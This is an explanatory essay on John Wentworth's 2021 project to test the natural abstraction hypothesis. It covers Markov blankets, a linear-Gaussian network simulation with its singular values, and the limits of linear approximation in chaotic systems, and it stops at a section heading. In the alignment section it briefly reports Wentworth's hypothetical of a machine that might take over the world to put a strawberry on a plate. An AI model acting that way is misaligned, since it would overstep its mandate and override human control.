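# Wentworth's 2021 progress report on testing the natural abstraction hypothesis

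## The natural abstraction hypothesis and Wentworth's six-month plan

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that most physical systems have compact summaries of everything about them that matters far away, that ordinary human concepts are these summaries, and that many other kinds of mind would learn the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, developed it in a series of posts on the online forum LessWrong. In April 2021 he set aside six months to build tools for testing it. On 20 September he described how the six months had gone in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* (2021).

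A resistor, for example, contains an enormous number of moving molecules, but an engineer predicting a circuit ignores their individual motions and keeps only the resistance R, which relates the voltage across the resistor to the current through it by V = IR. Wentworth argues in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro* (2021) that, given this summary, the molecular motions in the resistor are independent of those in a distant part of the circuit, because noise in between wipes out all other information about them. The molecules' positions and velocities are the low-level variables, and voltage, current and resistance are the high-level ones.

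Wentworth had given the general definition in an earlier post, *Public Static*. Let X be the detailed state of one part of a system and Y the state of some other part, with many noisy variables in between. A summary f(X) is a good abstraction of X if

P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)]

for every such far-away Y. Whoever knows f(X) can predict Y as well as someone who knows every detail of X. What f(X) retains is the information at a distance. A homelier case comes from *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*: someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end while knowing only which highway the middle leg uses and roughly when they will arrive.

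### Three claims, three experiments

Wentworth split the hypothesis into parts that one could test separately. He named them abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

Abstractability is the claim that for most physical systems the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Wentworth's informal evidence is that science works at all. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a slope, yet an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. A commenter on the LessWrong introduction replied that the social sciences are a notable exception, and that human values look more like their subject matter than like sleds. The proposed experiment was to run a reasonably detailed low-level simulation of something realistic, compute the information at a distance, and see whether it is low-dimensional.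 The same commenter pointed out that the answer may not be a clean yes or no. Adding a few more dimensions will usually improve predictions a little, as when one adds wind currents to a model of gas in a box, so the experiment should measure how quickly the improvements shrink.

Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. The experiment uses the same kind of simulation, but the experimenter checks what the summaries describe. If the simulation contains a chair, the summaries should include something like its position and shape.

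Readers attacked this part hardest. One wrote that cultures and academic fields divide the world up differently, and that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Another cited traditional Polynesian navigators, whose way of thinking about position baffled Western anthropologists, while the anthropologists' bird's-eye maps baffled the navigators. A third thought the claim plausible for trees but much less so for justice, since human ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history.

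Wentworth conceded that needs and values affect which concepts a mind uses. A tribe on an equatorial island, for example, may never need the concept "snow". But he claimed that the set of available concepts is approximately discrete. A mind can have or lack the concept "tree", but there is no natural concept arbitrarily close to "tree" and yet different from it. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with a good deal of cultural variety, which makes it harder to refute with examples of that variety. A continuum of slightly different tree concepts would count against it.

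He also had a positive argument, given most vividly in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. Yet there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting million-bit images into apples and non-apples, and picking one out by brute force would take around 2^1,000,000 labelled images. So the baby must start with a strong sense of what sorts of things get words. That seems right, but babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who coined the word, so the argument supports shared concepts among humans much better than concepts that humans share with other minds.

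That wider claim, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. To test it, Wentworth planned to train a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then look inside it for a matching model. When a reader suggested comparing the systems' predictions and recommendations instead, he answered that two systems could behave identically while using very different internal structures, and his claim is about the structures. He regarded convergence as the most mathematical of the three parts and hoped eventually for theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments. In April 2021 he was not sure what those theorems should state. He planned to find out by repeatedly training various systems, modeling what they learned, and testing the model on new cases,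 proving what he could along the way.

Wentworth aimed to build what he called a thermometer for abstractions, an algorithm that could take any environment in a fairly general class, find its abstractions and write them in a standard format. The ultimate test of the hypothesis would be to apply the algorithm to the real world and see whether it found objects that humans recognise. He did not specify in advance how many recognisable objects, or how close a match, would count as success, and a later reviewer of the introduction complained about this.

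### Why the answer matters for alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Wentworth starts from the idea that people care about high-level things such as trees, cars and other people, and that hardly anyone has preferences about quantum states. This makes it hard to write down what we want in physical terms, and hard to tell whether a machine's internal concepts match ours. If the hypothesis is true, both problems become easier, because many kinds of AI system would reliably acquire concepts close to human ones, and people could specify those concepts precisely. Designers could also search only among goals about macroscopic things and ignore the vast majority of conceivable goals, which are defined over quantum fields. Wentworth did not think this would be enough for safety. In reply to a reader, he imagined a machine with a perfect specification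 of "strawberry on a plate" that would produce a real strawberry on a real plate, but might still take over the world to do it.

### Bayes nets, blankets and bits

Wentworth does the mathematics with Bayes nets, which he also calls causal models. A Bayes net is a graph of variables in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, called its parents.

Take a row of cells X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, where each cell holds two bits, a colour (red or blue) and an arrow (up or down). Two fair coin flips set the first cell. Every later cell copies the colour of its left neighbour exactly. It copies the arrow too, but with one chance in ten of flipping it. Each cell's only parent is the cell to its left, so the probability of a whole row is a product of local terms:

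P[X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ] = P[X₀] · P[X₁ | X₀] · … · P[Xₙ | Xₙ₋₁]

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of a net, so that the parts are independent once the blanket's values are known. In the row, X₂ is a blanket between the cells on its left and those on its right, so once X₂ is known, X₀ gives no further information about X₅. X₃ and X₄ are also blankets, each further from X₀. In a solid object, a blanket is like a surface around a region, and in the interview Wentworth describes a series of blankets as nested spheres in space and time. "Far away" then means beyond many nested blankets, so no measure of distance is needed.

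Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits:

I(X; Y) = Σ P[x, y] · log₂( P[x, y] / (P[x] P[y]) )

For the row of cells it works out as follows.

| Cells compared | Bits from colour | Bits from arrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ and X₁ | 1 | 0.531 | 1.531 |
| X₀ and X₂ | 1 | 0.320 | 1.320 |
| X₀ and X₃ | 1 | 0.198 | 1.198 |
| X₀ and X₁₀ | 1 | 0.008 | 1.008 |

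Ten cells along, the arrow of X₀ is almost useless for prediction. X₁₀ points up with probability 0.554 if X₀ pointed up and 0.446 if X₀ pointed down. The colour is as useful as ever. So the colour, which is one of X₀'s two bits, is very nearly a complete summary f(X₀) for the distant end of the row.

In this toy example, the surviving bit is obvious because the set-up includes the rules for copying colours. In a realistic simulation, nobody knows beforehand which function of the molecules survives. The direct way to find it, described in Wentworth's *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), is to group together the values of X that give the same distribution for Y. In the toy example, the four possible states of X₀ fall approximately into two groups, red and blue.

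### Why he could not simply run the experiments

Lumping values together requires the distribution P[Y | X], and in a large system that is very expensive to compute. One has to add up the probabilities of everything that could have happened in between:

P[Y | X] = Σ_Z P[Y, Z | X]

where Z stands for all the intermediate variables. Between X₀ and X₁₀ lie nine cells with four states each, so the naive sum has 4⁹ = 262,144 terms for each pair of end states. For continuous variables the sum becomes an integral with as many dimensions as there are noisy variables in between, which in a simulated solid could be millions.

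For cells in a row, one can sum them out one at a time while keeping only a four-by-four table, so the work grows only in proportion to the row's length. In a sheet or a solid, each variable has neighbours on several sides, and summing one out links its neighbours to each other, so the table keeps growing. No efficient general method is known. Computing such distributions is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle for which even finding out whether a solution exists may be infeasible.

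In the progress report, Wentworth calls the problem #P-complete, a slightly stronger label. He told a commenter that he meant computing the distribution of some variables in a Bayes net given some others, with no restrictions on the net or the choice of variables. Because there are no restrictions, the result is about the worst case, and a chair is presumably far from the worst case. Wentworth had already said in April that the problem need not be intractable in practice, but that anyone attacking it would need heuristics and approximations from the start.

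Storage is a separate difficulty. His example is the chair. Suppose one wants the distribution over the states of some little patches of wood in a leg, given the states of some patches in the seat. Written out in full, the table has roughly

(number of states per patch)^(number of patches)

entries. With 10 states per patch and 25 patches in each place, the seat has 10²⁵ possible configurations and so does the leg. The table needs an entry for every pair, which makes 10⁵⁰, or about as many entries as there are atoms in the Earth. Each extra patch multiplies that by ten, and 50 patches is a very coarse chair.

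Even if the hypothesis were true, the table would still be too large. Suppose three numbers with 10 possible values each summarised the seat. A table giving the leg's distribution for each value of the summary would still have 10³ × 10²⁵ = 10²⁸ entries, and a table listing the summary for each seat configuration would have another 10²⁵. One needs formulas instead of tables, and so must know what form the formulas take. Wentworth was confident that compact forms exist, because human brains handle chairs without exponential amounts of storage. His main goal for the six months was therefore to make the experiments feasible, through theorems, algorithms, working code and proofs of concept.

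### The six months

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on the long-run future, including AI safety, funded the project. Its *May 2021* grant report (2021) lists a $35,000 grant to Wentworth, with a payout date of 2 April, to develop tools to test the hypothesis. Four of the six fund managers gave the application the maximum score, one gave it a lower score and one did not score it. Evan Hubinger, who explained the decision in the report, found the work exciting because it could reveal how AI models use abstractions. The work was also relevant to a scenario in Wentworth's earlier essay "Alignment By Default", in which trained models learn human-like concepts without being designed to. Hubinger did not expect the results to change his view of that scenario much. He wrote that he would have backed the grant even if he had not liked the project, because researchers with a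 good record deserve "a sort of tenure".

Wentworth posted the project introduction on 6 April and a simulation of a linear network on 15 April. On 15 July he posted a generalization of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, an old result in statistics about when data have compact summaries. He posted the Telephone Theorem, about what happens to information as it passes through many layers of a system, on 31 August, and the progress report three weeks later.

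The report is informal. Wentworth calls it a "story telling" post, more about his research process and reasoning than about results, and warns that it uses technical ideas he has not yet explained properly anywhere. The proofs are in other posts, and he recommends against reading the July one "unless you want dense math". The report contains no new experimental data. For its most ambitious claim, a general formula for abstractions, he gives what he describes as rough mathematical arguments and no general proof. A later reviewer praised him for keeping the community informed but advised most people to wait for the final report.

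The progress report is better evidence of how Wentworth was thinking in September 2021 than of whether the hypothesis is true. He is unusually frank about wrong turns, including a key result that he found, dismissed as a dead end and came back to two and a half months later. When a commenter asked what software and how much computing power he had in mind for the experiments, he said he would post that when the time came, since writing the code would take far less time than the theory. He started the project with a working proof of concept for linear systems and planned to extend it to more complicated ones.

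## The simulation of a linear network that the project started from

The proof of concept was a simulated network in which every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus random noise. In such a network, Wentworth could find the information at a distance with ordinary matrix operations instead of enormous sums over everything in between. He ran the simulation shortly before he announced the project and published it soon afterwards in *Computing Natural Abstractions*. He told a commenter that he had strongly expected it to work, and that a talk he gave the previous December already contained all the ideas.

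Each variable in the network follows the rule

Xⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ Xᵢ + εⱼ

where the sum runs over the parents of Xⱼ, the weights w are fixed numbers and ε is independent noise from a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Wentworth chose this linear-Gaussian form because it should approximate any system with smooth dynamics and small noise. He suggests picturing a solid object in a heat bath, whose small chunks push elastically on each other while thermal noise buffets them.

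The network had 50,000 variables, or nodes, laid out on a flat sheet. Wentworth connected them using a Delaunay triangulation, a standard way of joining scattered points into triangles that avoids long thin ones. Nodes therefore interact only with their neighbours, and since the sheet is over 200 nodes across, most pairs are far apart, as in physical space. He drew the weights at random from a normal distribution with variance 2/3. Then he picked three random neighbourhoods of roughly 110 nodes each and asked how many numbers about the first he would need to predict the second as well as possible, and then the third.

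### Why the rank of a matrix counts summary variables

The covariance of two variables measures how much they vary together. Let X be the list of variables in one neighbourhood and Y the list in another, all with mean zero. Write C_YX for the table of covariances between each variable in Y and each variable in X, and C_XX for the covariances within X. When all the variables are jointly Gaussian, learning that X = x changes the distribution of Y in only one way. It shifts the mean of Y to

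C_YX · C_XX⁻¹ · x

and the spread of Y around that mean is the same whatever x is. So x matters for predicting Y only through this product.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. If C_YX has rank k, it can be written as B·A, where A has only k rows. The product above becomes B · (A · C_XX⁻¹ · x), and the part in brackets is a list of k numbers. Those k numbers predict Y as well as all of x does, and no shorter list of linear summaries is enough. This list is the f(X) in the definition of a good abstraction, and its length is the rank of C_YX.

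*A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) gives a small example in which two hidden variables connect one group of three variables to another group of three. The 3-by-3 matrix of covariances between the groups has rank 2 because the groups are correlated only through the two hidden variables.

Wentworth found the rank with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of pieces, each pairing one weighted combination of the X variables with one weighted combination of the Y variables. The strength of each piece is its singular value, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Wentworth also used the weights in each piece as the weights of a summary variable. This gives the right number of summaries but generally the wrong weights, because it leaves out the factor C_XX⁻¹. The omission matters for one of his results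 below.

### A chain with two lanes

Why should the rank be small when the neighbourhoods contain a hundred variables each? Consider a chain of columns, each with a left and a right variable:

Lₜ₊₁ = 0.7 Lₜ + 0.2 Rₜ + noise

Rₜ₊₁ = 0.2 Lₜ + 0.7 Rₜ + noise

The two starting variables, L₀ and R₀, are independent with variance 1. The covariance between variables in different columns follows from the trek rule, as Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma (2008) call it in *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models*. Each route that links the two variables through a common source contributes the product of the weights along it and the variance of the noise at its source, and the covariance is the sum of these contributions. L₀ and L₂ are linked by one route that stays on the left (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and another that crosses over and back (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so their covariance is 0.53. The covariance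 of L₀ with R₂ is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.28.

Each step multiplies the sum L + R by 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and the difference L − R by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, then adds noise. After t steps, the two singular values of the covariance table are 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ.

| Steps | First singular value (sum) | Second singular value (difference) | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
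| 10 | 0.35 | 0.00098 | 0.0028 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 32 | 0.034 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

Both directions shrink, but the difference shrinks so much faster that after a few dozen steps only the sum is left for practical purposes. The exact rank stays at 2 however long the chain is, because 0.5ᵗ never reaches zero. A network with a hundred variables side by side has a hundred such directions, and repeated multiplication makes their sizes diverge in the same way, so the strongest few soon become much larger than the rest.

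### What Wentworth measured

The table gives the nine largest singular values for each pair of neighbourhoods, and also gives each value as a fraction of the largest in its list.

| | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Fraction of largest | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 | Fraction of largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599,000 | 1 | 7.50 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| 2 | 122 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.88 × 10¹⁰ | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.51 × 10⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
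| 4 | 0.00103 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,240 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 0.000202 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14.6 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 6 | 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.53 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 7 | 5.35 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.102 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 8 | 4.95 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0180 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 9 | 2.56 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000590 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Standard computer arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so a singular value 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest is indistinguishable from zero. That leaves at most seven summary variables for the first pair and at most eight for the second. But in Wentworth's experience, a singular value decomposition often loses about half of those digits, so he usually trusts ratios only down to about 10⁻⁸. By that standard, each pair probably has three summary variables. The neighbourhoods in the first pair contain 109 and 129 nodes.

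He then compared the summaries of neighbourhood 1 from the two calculations. The first two directions matched almost perfectly, with correlations of about 0.996. The next few were also well correlated, and the rest looked like noise. So two of the three numbers that summarise neighbourhood 1 for an observer in neighbourhood 2 also seem to summarise it for an observer in neighbourhood 3. The hypothesis needs something like this, because observers who each needed a different summary would have no single concept to share.

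The calculation might simply have been rediscovering the edge of the neighbourhood. The variables on the edge form a Markov blanket for the interior, so they are automatically a complete summary of the interior for the variables outside. To test this explanation, Wentworth fixed the centre of a neighbourhood and increased its radius. The number of edge variables grew, but the number of summary variables stayed flat. For comparison, a neighbourhood on a regular triangular grid has 36 edge nodes at radius 6 and 60 at radius 10, both far more than the three summary variables.

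He also replaced the sheet with an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. With 50,000 nodes and six links each, a typical pair in such a graph is only about six steps apart. The summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and matched each other only some of the time. Wentworth thought this was surprisingly good for neighbourhoods so close together. He also regards these graphs as poor models of physical systems, since even social networks and gene regulation have more local clustering. The result fits the account of the two-lane chain, in which the directions separate less over fewer steps.

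### The cut-off and the units

All the numbers come from one run of the script. Wentworth reports that other runs usually look similar, though the summary may have two, four or five variables instead of three, and more or fewer directions may match. The main failures came when two neighbourhoods were very close or overlapped. He gives no counts over many runs, but the effect is large enough that this is a minor worry, and a smaller one than the cut-off.

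Sullivant and colleagues proved that, except for special coincidences among the weights, the exact rank equals the smallest number of nodes that can block every route the trek rule adds up. Three nodes seem unlikely to block every such route between two neighbourhoods of 110 in a triangulated sheet, so the exact rank is very probably much larger than three. The small number is instead a numerical rank, the number of directions whose strength exceeds a threshold. This is compatible with the hypothesis, because nobody expects summaries to be perfect. But Wentworth's threshold comes from the precision of computer arithmetic, which has nothing to do with how useful a direction is for prediction. If he had required a direction to be at least a thousandth as strong as the strongest, he would have counted one summary variable for the first pair and two for the second.

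Covariances also depend on units. Measuring a variable in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its covariances with other variables by a thousand. Changing units leaves the exact rank alone but can change which directions fall below a threshold. Suppose one pair of variables, one in each neighbourhood, has standard deviations of a million and a correlation of 0.01, and a second, independent pair has standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The covariances are 10¹⁰ and 0.99, so a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ relative to the largest discards the second pair, even though it shares 2.8 bits of information and the first shares only 0.00007 bits.

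The match between vantage points has the same weakness. Suppose a neighbourhood has two independent variables, X₁ with standard deviation 1,000 and X₂ with standard deviation 1. One distant observer sees X₁/1000 + X₂ plus noise, and another sees X₁/1000 − X₂ plus noise. The two signals from the neighbourhood are uncorrelated, yet the covariances of (X₁, X₂) with the two observations, (1000, 1) and (1000, −1), point in almost exactly the same direction. Multiplying by the missing factor C_XX⁻¹ would have distinguished them. So part of the 0.996 could come from a few high-variance nodes in neighbourhood 1 that dominate every comparison.

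This is a real possibility in Wentworth's network. The leading singular value for one pair of neighbourhoods is more than a million times that for the other, in the same units, so the scale of the variables must differ greatly across the network. One reader came close to the problem when he asked whether principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most within a single neighbourhood, would give the same summaries. Wentworth thought it roughly would if the neighbourhood were large enough to contain many widely separated chunks. The reader replied that in a small neighbourhood the method would also pick up internal dynamics invisible from outside.

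There is a standard repair. *Canonical correlation analysis* rescales both neighbourhoods so that units drop out. As *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents*, the opening post of a later LessWrong series, explains, this turns any two Gaussian vectors into a stack of independent pairs of numbers, each pair with its own correlation ρ. The information they share is then

I(X; Y) = −½ Σᵢ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²)

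and one can count how many pairs are needed to reach, say, 99% of it. That would be a direct measurement of how compact the summary is. The same post predicts that, because correlations weaken with distance, shared summaries should lose their components one at a time. If so, "three" is the answer for a particular distance and a particular tolerance for error. I would still expect a small number from Wentworth's network, since the mechanism in the two-lane chain does not depend on units, but his figures do not establish which small number.

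### Weights at a critical point

Wentworth reports choosing weights at the boundary between two cases that are easy to summarize, both of which he calls boring. If weights are small, noise wipes out all information over a distance, while large weights give the whole system one giant principal component, a single pattern of variation that swamps all others. Something more complicated could happen at the boundary, and he argues that if the system abstracts well there, it should abstract well everywhere.

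The two-lane chain has the same two regimes. With noise of variance 1 in every variable, the sum in column 0 gives 0.019 bits about column 10 and 0.002 bits about column 20, and the information keeps falling towards zero with distance. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.2 instead, each step multiplies the sum by 1.1. The signal then outgrows the noise added at each step, and the information levels off at about 0.14 bits however long the chain is.

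It is less clear whether a variance of 2/3 is the boundary for the triangulated sheet. A triangulation of a flat sheet has just under three edges per node, so nodes have about three parents on average. If the weights average zero, a node's expected variance is therefore about 3 × 2/3 = 2 times that of its parents, plus noise. This does not settle whether signals grow, because a few unusually large weights raise the expectation, and the variance of typical nodes may grow much more slowly. Still, singular values of 7.5 × 10¹¹ suggest that signals grow in this network. Wentworth does not show results for a range of weights, which would have located the boundary.

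The bigger gap is that the argument covers only the overall size of weights drawn independently at random, while real systems can have weights with a pattern. For example, suppose a flat ribbon cable has 110 wires side by side, and each point on a wire copies the previous point on the same wire with a little noise. This is also a linear-Gaussian network on a sheet with only local links, but all 110 directions fade at the same rate. None ever becomes much larger than the others, so the summary of a stretch of cable is as large as the cable's width. One commenter had a related worry about optimized systems, where many parameters are carefully adjusted to keep some quantity under control, an arrangement that random weights would rarely produce. Wentworth answered that he expected optimization to help, because it would make information about whatever the optimizer cares about available wherever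 it is needed, though he had not worked out all the mathematics.

So locality and noise alone do not guarantee compact summaries. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023) point out that information of this kind is clearly not low-dimensional in every possible mathematical structure. Whether it is low-dimensional in our universe is an empirical question.

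### What the result can and cannot support

The experiment is modest evidence for abstractability. Nobody designed this network to have good summaries, but it has them, for a reason one can follow step by step. That makes it more plausible that a warm solid or a quiet room would have them too. However, Wentworth had proposed a reasonably detailed simulation of something realistic, and a random network doesn't simulate any particular thing. The flat sheet was also the only spatial layout he reported. When a reader asked about two or three dimensions of space, he answered that Erdős–Rényi graphs, which naturally embed in many dimensions, had worked reasonably well, so he expected the two- and three-dimensional cases to work at least as well.

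The simulation has no bearing on human-compatibility. People have no words for parts of a randomly weighted network, so there is nothing to compare the three summary variables with. A simulated chair would have allowed a comparison, because everyone knows roughly what its summary should be. The simulation also doesn't test convergence, since no system learned anything. The same formula produced both summaries of neighbourhood 1, so their agreement is between two vantage points, not two kinds of mind. Convergence does require that agreement, though, because minds in different places could hardly settle on the same concepts if the useful summaries differed from place to place.

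Wentworth thought the method could automatically discover abstractions in physical systems where noise stays small, which in practice means systems with friction in most of their moving parts. He suggested it might also serve as a transparency tool for a machine learning model with a large, deep network of computations, nearly linear behaviour and roughly Gaussian variables, but he called this use hypothetical because he had no such model to hand. Mainly he wanted clues to a theory that would hold beyond the linear case.

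In a comment under the post, Wentworth left a note to himself that the summary size in the radius experiment seemed basically constant as the neighbourhood grew, and that a generalization of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem probably applied. Roughly, under the classical theorem, independent data points must come from an exponential family if a fixed number of summary statistics is enough however many points one collects. A growing neighbourhood with a fixed number of summaries looks similar, except that its variables are not independent. One reader doubted that the pattern would hold in two or three dimensions. Wentworth spent a couple of months on the generalization that summer, after his plan to extend the simulation to more complicated systems had failed because of chaos.

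## Why linear approximation failed for chaotic systems

Wentworth planned to extend the linear simulation to harder systems a little at a time. A smooth system looks almost linear if one zooms in far enough, as a short piece of a curve looks straight. If each variable Xⱼ is a smooth function of its parents, then small changes around the current values obey

ΔXⱼ ≈ Σᵢ (∂Xⱼ/∂Xᵢ) · ΔXᵢ

so the slopes ∂Xⱼ/∂Xᵢ do the job of the fixed weights in the linear network. Unlike those weights, the slopes change with the state of the system, so each linear picture holds only inside a small box of states. Wentworth hoped that calculations inside such boxes would be enough to find the abstractions of at least some chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow until they ruin long-range predictions.

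Wentworth expected to develop the theory through experiments. He would write code, run it on a slightly more complicated system, look for useful principles in the results, and use them to write better code. In the September progress report, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he calls this loop of engineering, experiment and theory "the fast way to make progress". He explained in the AXRP interview why he wanted to move fast. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, needed ten years to work out a handful of important concepts. Wentworth considers him a genius of the kind that appears once in 50 or 100 years, so a field that can't wait for another Shannon needs a faster method.

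### What chaos leaves behind

Wentworth thought chaos was a main reason why compact summaries exist. He had argued this in a primer on chaos, posted on LessWrong shortly before the project began, using the example of a frictionless billiard table. Suppose a player shoots a ball along a row of evenly spaced balls, and the aim is off by a small angle Δθ. If the spacing is L and each ball has radius R, the second ball leaves with an error of about (L/2R)·Δθ, the third with (L/2R)²·Δθ, and so on. With a radius of 3 cm and a spacing of 30 cm, each collision multiplies the error by five. An initial error of a thousandth of a degree becomes about 16 degrees after six collisions, and the ball then misses the next one in the row.

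The total energy, however, stays predictable because collisions pass energy from ball to ball without changing the total. Someone who knows it to within 1% at the start still knows it to within 1% a million collisions later. The same is true of the number of balls and the size of the table. For gas molecules in a box, these quantities are the energy, particle number and volume used in the physics of an ideal gas. Chaos makes all other information about the initial state useless for predicting the far future.

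Strictly, the frictionless table destroys no information, because its motion is reversible, but the player's information becomes useless. Early on, the player knows the leading digits of each position and nothing about the digits far down the decimal expansion. Collisions mix the two until the player knows a lot about how they are related but almost nothing about the leading digits alone. Wentworth compares this to being told that two hidden coins landed the same way up, which doesn't reveal how either one landed.

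This supports abstractability only in part. Wentworth pointed out in the primer that a summary of a mole of variables (about 6 × 10²³) would not help if it contained a mole minus ten million numbers. Chaos explains why some information disappears, but not how much remains. One reader objected that chaos has little to do with concepts such as "humorous" or "accurate". Wentworth agreed that physical chaos does not produce all human abstractions, but still claimed that information at a distance does.

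### What a Lyapunov exponent measures

Wentworth thought he could calculate "something like a Lyapunov exponent" locally and deduce the abstractions from it. A Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which small errors grow. For a system described by one number, with the rule xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ), each step multiplies a small error by the slope f′ at the current point. The exponent is the average of the logarithms of those slopes over a very long run:

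λ = lim (1/n) · log₂ | f′(x₀) · f′(x₁) · … · f′(xₙ₋₁) |, as n → ∞

With base-2 logarithms, λ is in bits per step, and λ = 1 means that errors double at each step on average. Systems described by many numbers have one exponent for each independent direction, and some may be negative or zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives an example in which an error is multiplied by 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps. The error grows 32-fold overall, which is an average doubling per step, even though it shrinks on the third step.

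The slope at one point is local, but the Lyapunov exponent averages error growth over everywhere the system goes. Bishop (2015), in *Supplement to Chaos*, explains that the long-run limit defining the exponent exists under mild conditions and is usually the same for almost every starting point. ChaosBook, an online textbook on chaotic dynamics, describes the exponent as a global measure. Someone confined to one small box can measure only how fast errors grow there, which Wentworth hoped would be enough.

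### The loop outside the box

Wentworth argues that linear approximation is not enough for chaotic systems. The state of a chaotic system traces a path that eventually comes back arbitrarily close to where it began, without ever repeating exactly. Inside a small box around the starting point, the path is a short, nearly straight segment, and later another segment passes close beside it. Between the two segments, the path makes a big loop outside the box, and one cannot tell from inside the box where the loop goes. So one also cannot tell from the box whether the system is chaotic, or which information chaos will wipe out.

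Wentworth calls this a "hand-wavy intuition", but a standard theorem about differential equations makes it precise. Near any state where a smooth system is not at rest, one can choose coordinates that turn all the paths into parallel straight lines. For a system with three variables, two numbers then identify the line that the state is on. These numbers stay fixed while the state is in the box, so within a small enough box every such system has two perfectly conserved quantities, whether or not it is chaotic. When a path leaves the box and returns, it may come back on a different line, with new values for both numbers. Some combination of the two, such as the energy, may keep its value, but which combination does so depends on the path outside the box.

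A path can come back arbitrarily close to its start without being cyclic or chaotic. For example, if a point moves around a circle by an irrational fraction of a turn each step, it never returns exactly, and an error in its position never grows. Wentworth leaves out this case when he writes that a path which returned exactly would be cyclic rather than chaotic, as if these were the only two possibilities. Chaos needs both growing errors and paths that return, a combination the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "stretching and folding", although it also reports that there is no agreed definition of chaos.

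### Two maps with the same slope

An illustration that is not Wentworth's shows why the stretching alone is not enough. Take two rules for updating a number x that starts between 0 and 1:

- the plain map, x → 2x
- the wrapped map, x → 2x mod 1, which doubles x and then drops the whole-number part, so that 0.6 becomes 0.2

Both maps have slope 2 everywhere, except at x = ½, where the wrapped map jumps. Both have a Lyapunov exponent of one bit per step. For any x below ½ the two maps give identical results, so in a box from 0.25 to 0.35, for example, the linear approximation is exact for both.

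Suppose an observer knows the first ten binary digits of the starting value, so the uncertainty is an interval of width 2⁻¹⁰. The interval doubles in width at each step under both maps. Whether this matters depends on how wide the whole range of possible values is.

| Step | Width of the uncertain interval | Range of the plain map | Bits still known, plain map | Range of the wrapped map | Bits still known, wrapped map |
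|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1024 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1/512 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 512 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain map, the range of possible values grows as fast as the error, so the observer still has ten bits of information after ten steps. Under the wrapped map, the range stays fixed, so the observer can predict nothing after ten steps. A reader of Wentworth's primer made a similar point about growing populations. If 1,000 cells double every hour and the initial count is off by 1%, the absolute error after ten hours is 10,240 cells, but this is still 1% of the population.

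The same thing happens in reverse, when one tries to work out the start from the end. After ten steps of the plain map, starting values of 0.3 and 0.8 become 307.2 and 819.2, which are easy to tell apart. The wrapped map turns both into 0.2. It does the same to 1,024 different starting values, spaced evenly between 0 and 1, so a reading of 0.2 gives no information about the first ten binary digits of the start. Each step of the wrapped map deletes the leading digit and moves the rest up one place. Wentworth describes chaos in nearly the same terms on the AXRP podcast, where he says that the first ten bits of a state depend on the first 11 bits one step earlier, the first 12 bits two steps earlier, and so on.

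Unlike the billiard table, the wrapped map cannot be reversed, so it destroys information. But the loss depends on the wrapping, which happens at one place and cannot be detected anywhere else.

### How much the argument rules out

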